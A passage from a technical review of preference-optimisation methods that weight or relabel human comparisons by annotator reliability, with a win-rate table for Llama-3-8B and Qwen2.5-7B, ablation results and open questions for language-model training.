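| Labels | Method | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with RGPO | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B with RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 30.3% | – | 49.1% | – |
| MultiPref | DPO | 35.6% | 38.3% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| MultiPref | SimPO | 60.5% | 63.3% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| MultiPref | IPO | 42.0% | 42.9% | 54.6% | 55.8% |
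| HelpSteer2 | DPO | 28.8% | 31.8% | 44.3% | 46.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | SimPO | 28.6% | 40.3% | 31.0% | 38.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | IPO | 38.7% | 38.8% | 47.6% | 48.2% |

RGPO raised the win rate in all 12 comparisons, eight of them significantly. But on HelpSteer2, every trained version of Qwen did worse than the starting model, with or without RGPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult questions, however, DPO and IPO improved Qwen with the same labels.

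Most of the gain seems to come from relabelling the pairs. For Llama with DPO on MultiPref, removing the reliability estimates lowered the win rate from 38.3% to 35.8%, almost as low as plain DPO's, while removing only the weights lowered it to 37.5%. Relabelling also raised the share of ties on MultiPref from 12% to 29%, so RGPO trained on about 7,400 pairs instead of 9,200. Some of the benefit may therefore come from discarding contested pairs, which wouldn't require a reliability estimate for each annotator. Huang and colleagues tested a filter based on annotators' stated confidence, which reached a win rate of only 36.1%, but they didn't test one that dropped the pairs with the closest votes and removed as many pairs as RGPO did.

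*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives every comparison its own reliability between 0 and 1. With as many reliabilities as labels, almost any reward could fit the data. The method therefore relies on a penalty similar to R³M's and on most comparisons being right.

### What the robot experiments leave open

The mathematics of slips and reliability is the same for robots and chatbots, and so is the sharp decline as labels approach chance. It is less clear whether the training loop has the same effects. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of pairs, so a wrong label doesn't change what annotators see next. A wrong label can change what they see if the developer collects new comparisons after each round of training. Wen and colleagues found that people made more mistakes when judging the trained model, which suggests that the next labels could then be worse. With a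 robot, the opposite often happens, because its successes become easier to recognise as it improves.

Signed trust is also untested in language model training. Hosseini and colleagues discuss RE-PO and RGPO as related work but tested their own method only on artificial data and control tasks. In principle, RE-PO's formula reverses an annotator's labels once the annotator's reliability falls well below one half, but RE-PO starts every annotator at one half or above.

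The experiments with added errors and with RGPO used models of at most 8 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues expect larger models to tolerate noise better but not to resolve systematic conflicts between annotators. They also found very few public datasets with several labels per pair. One of these, MultiPref, has labels from both ordinary annotators and domain experts, so researchers could use it to make the comparison of experts and novices that is missing for control tasks. But the analysis of RGPO gives only one distribution of reliability for all 227 people.
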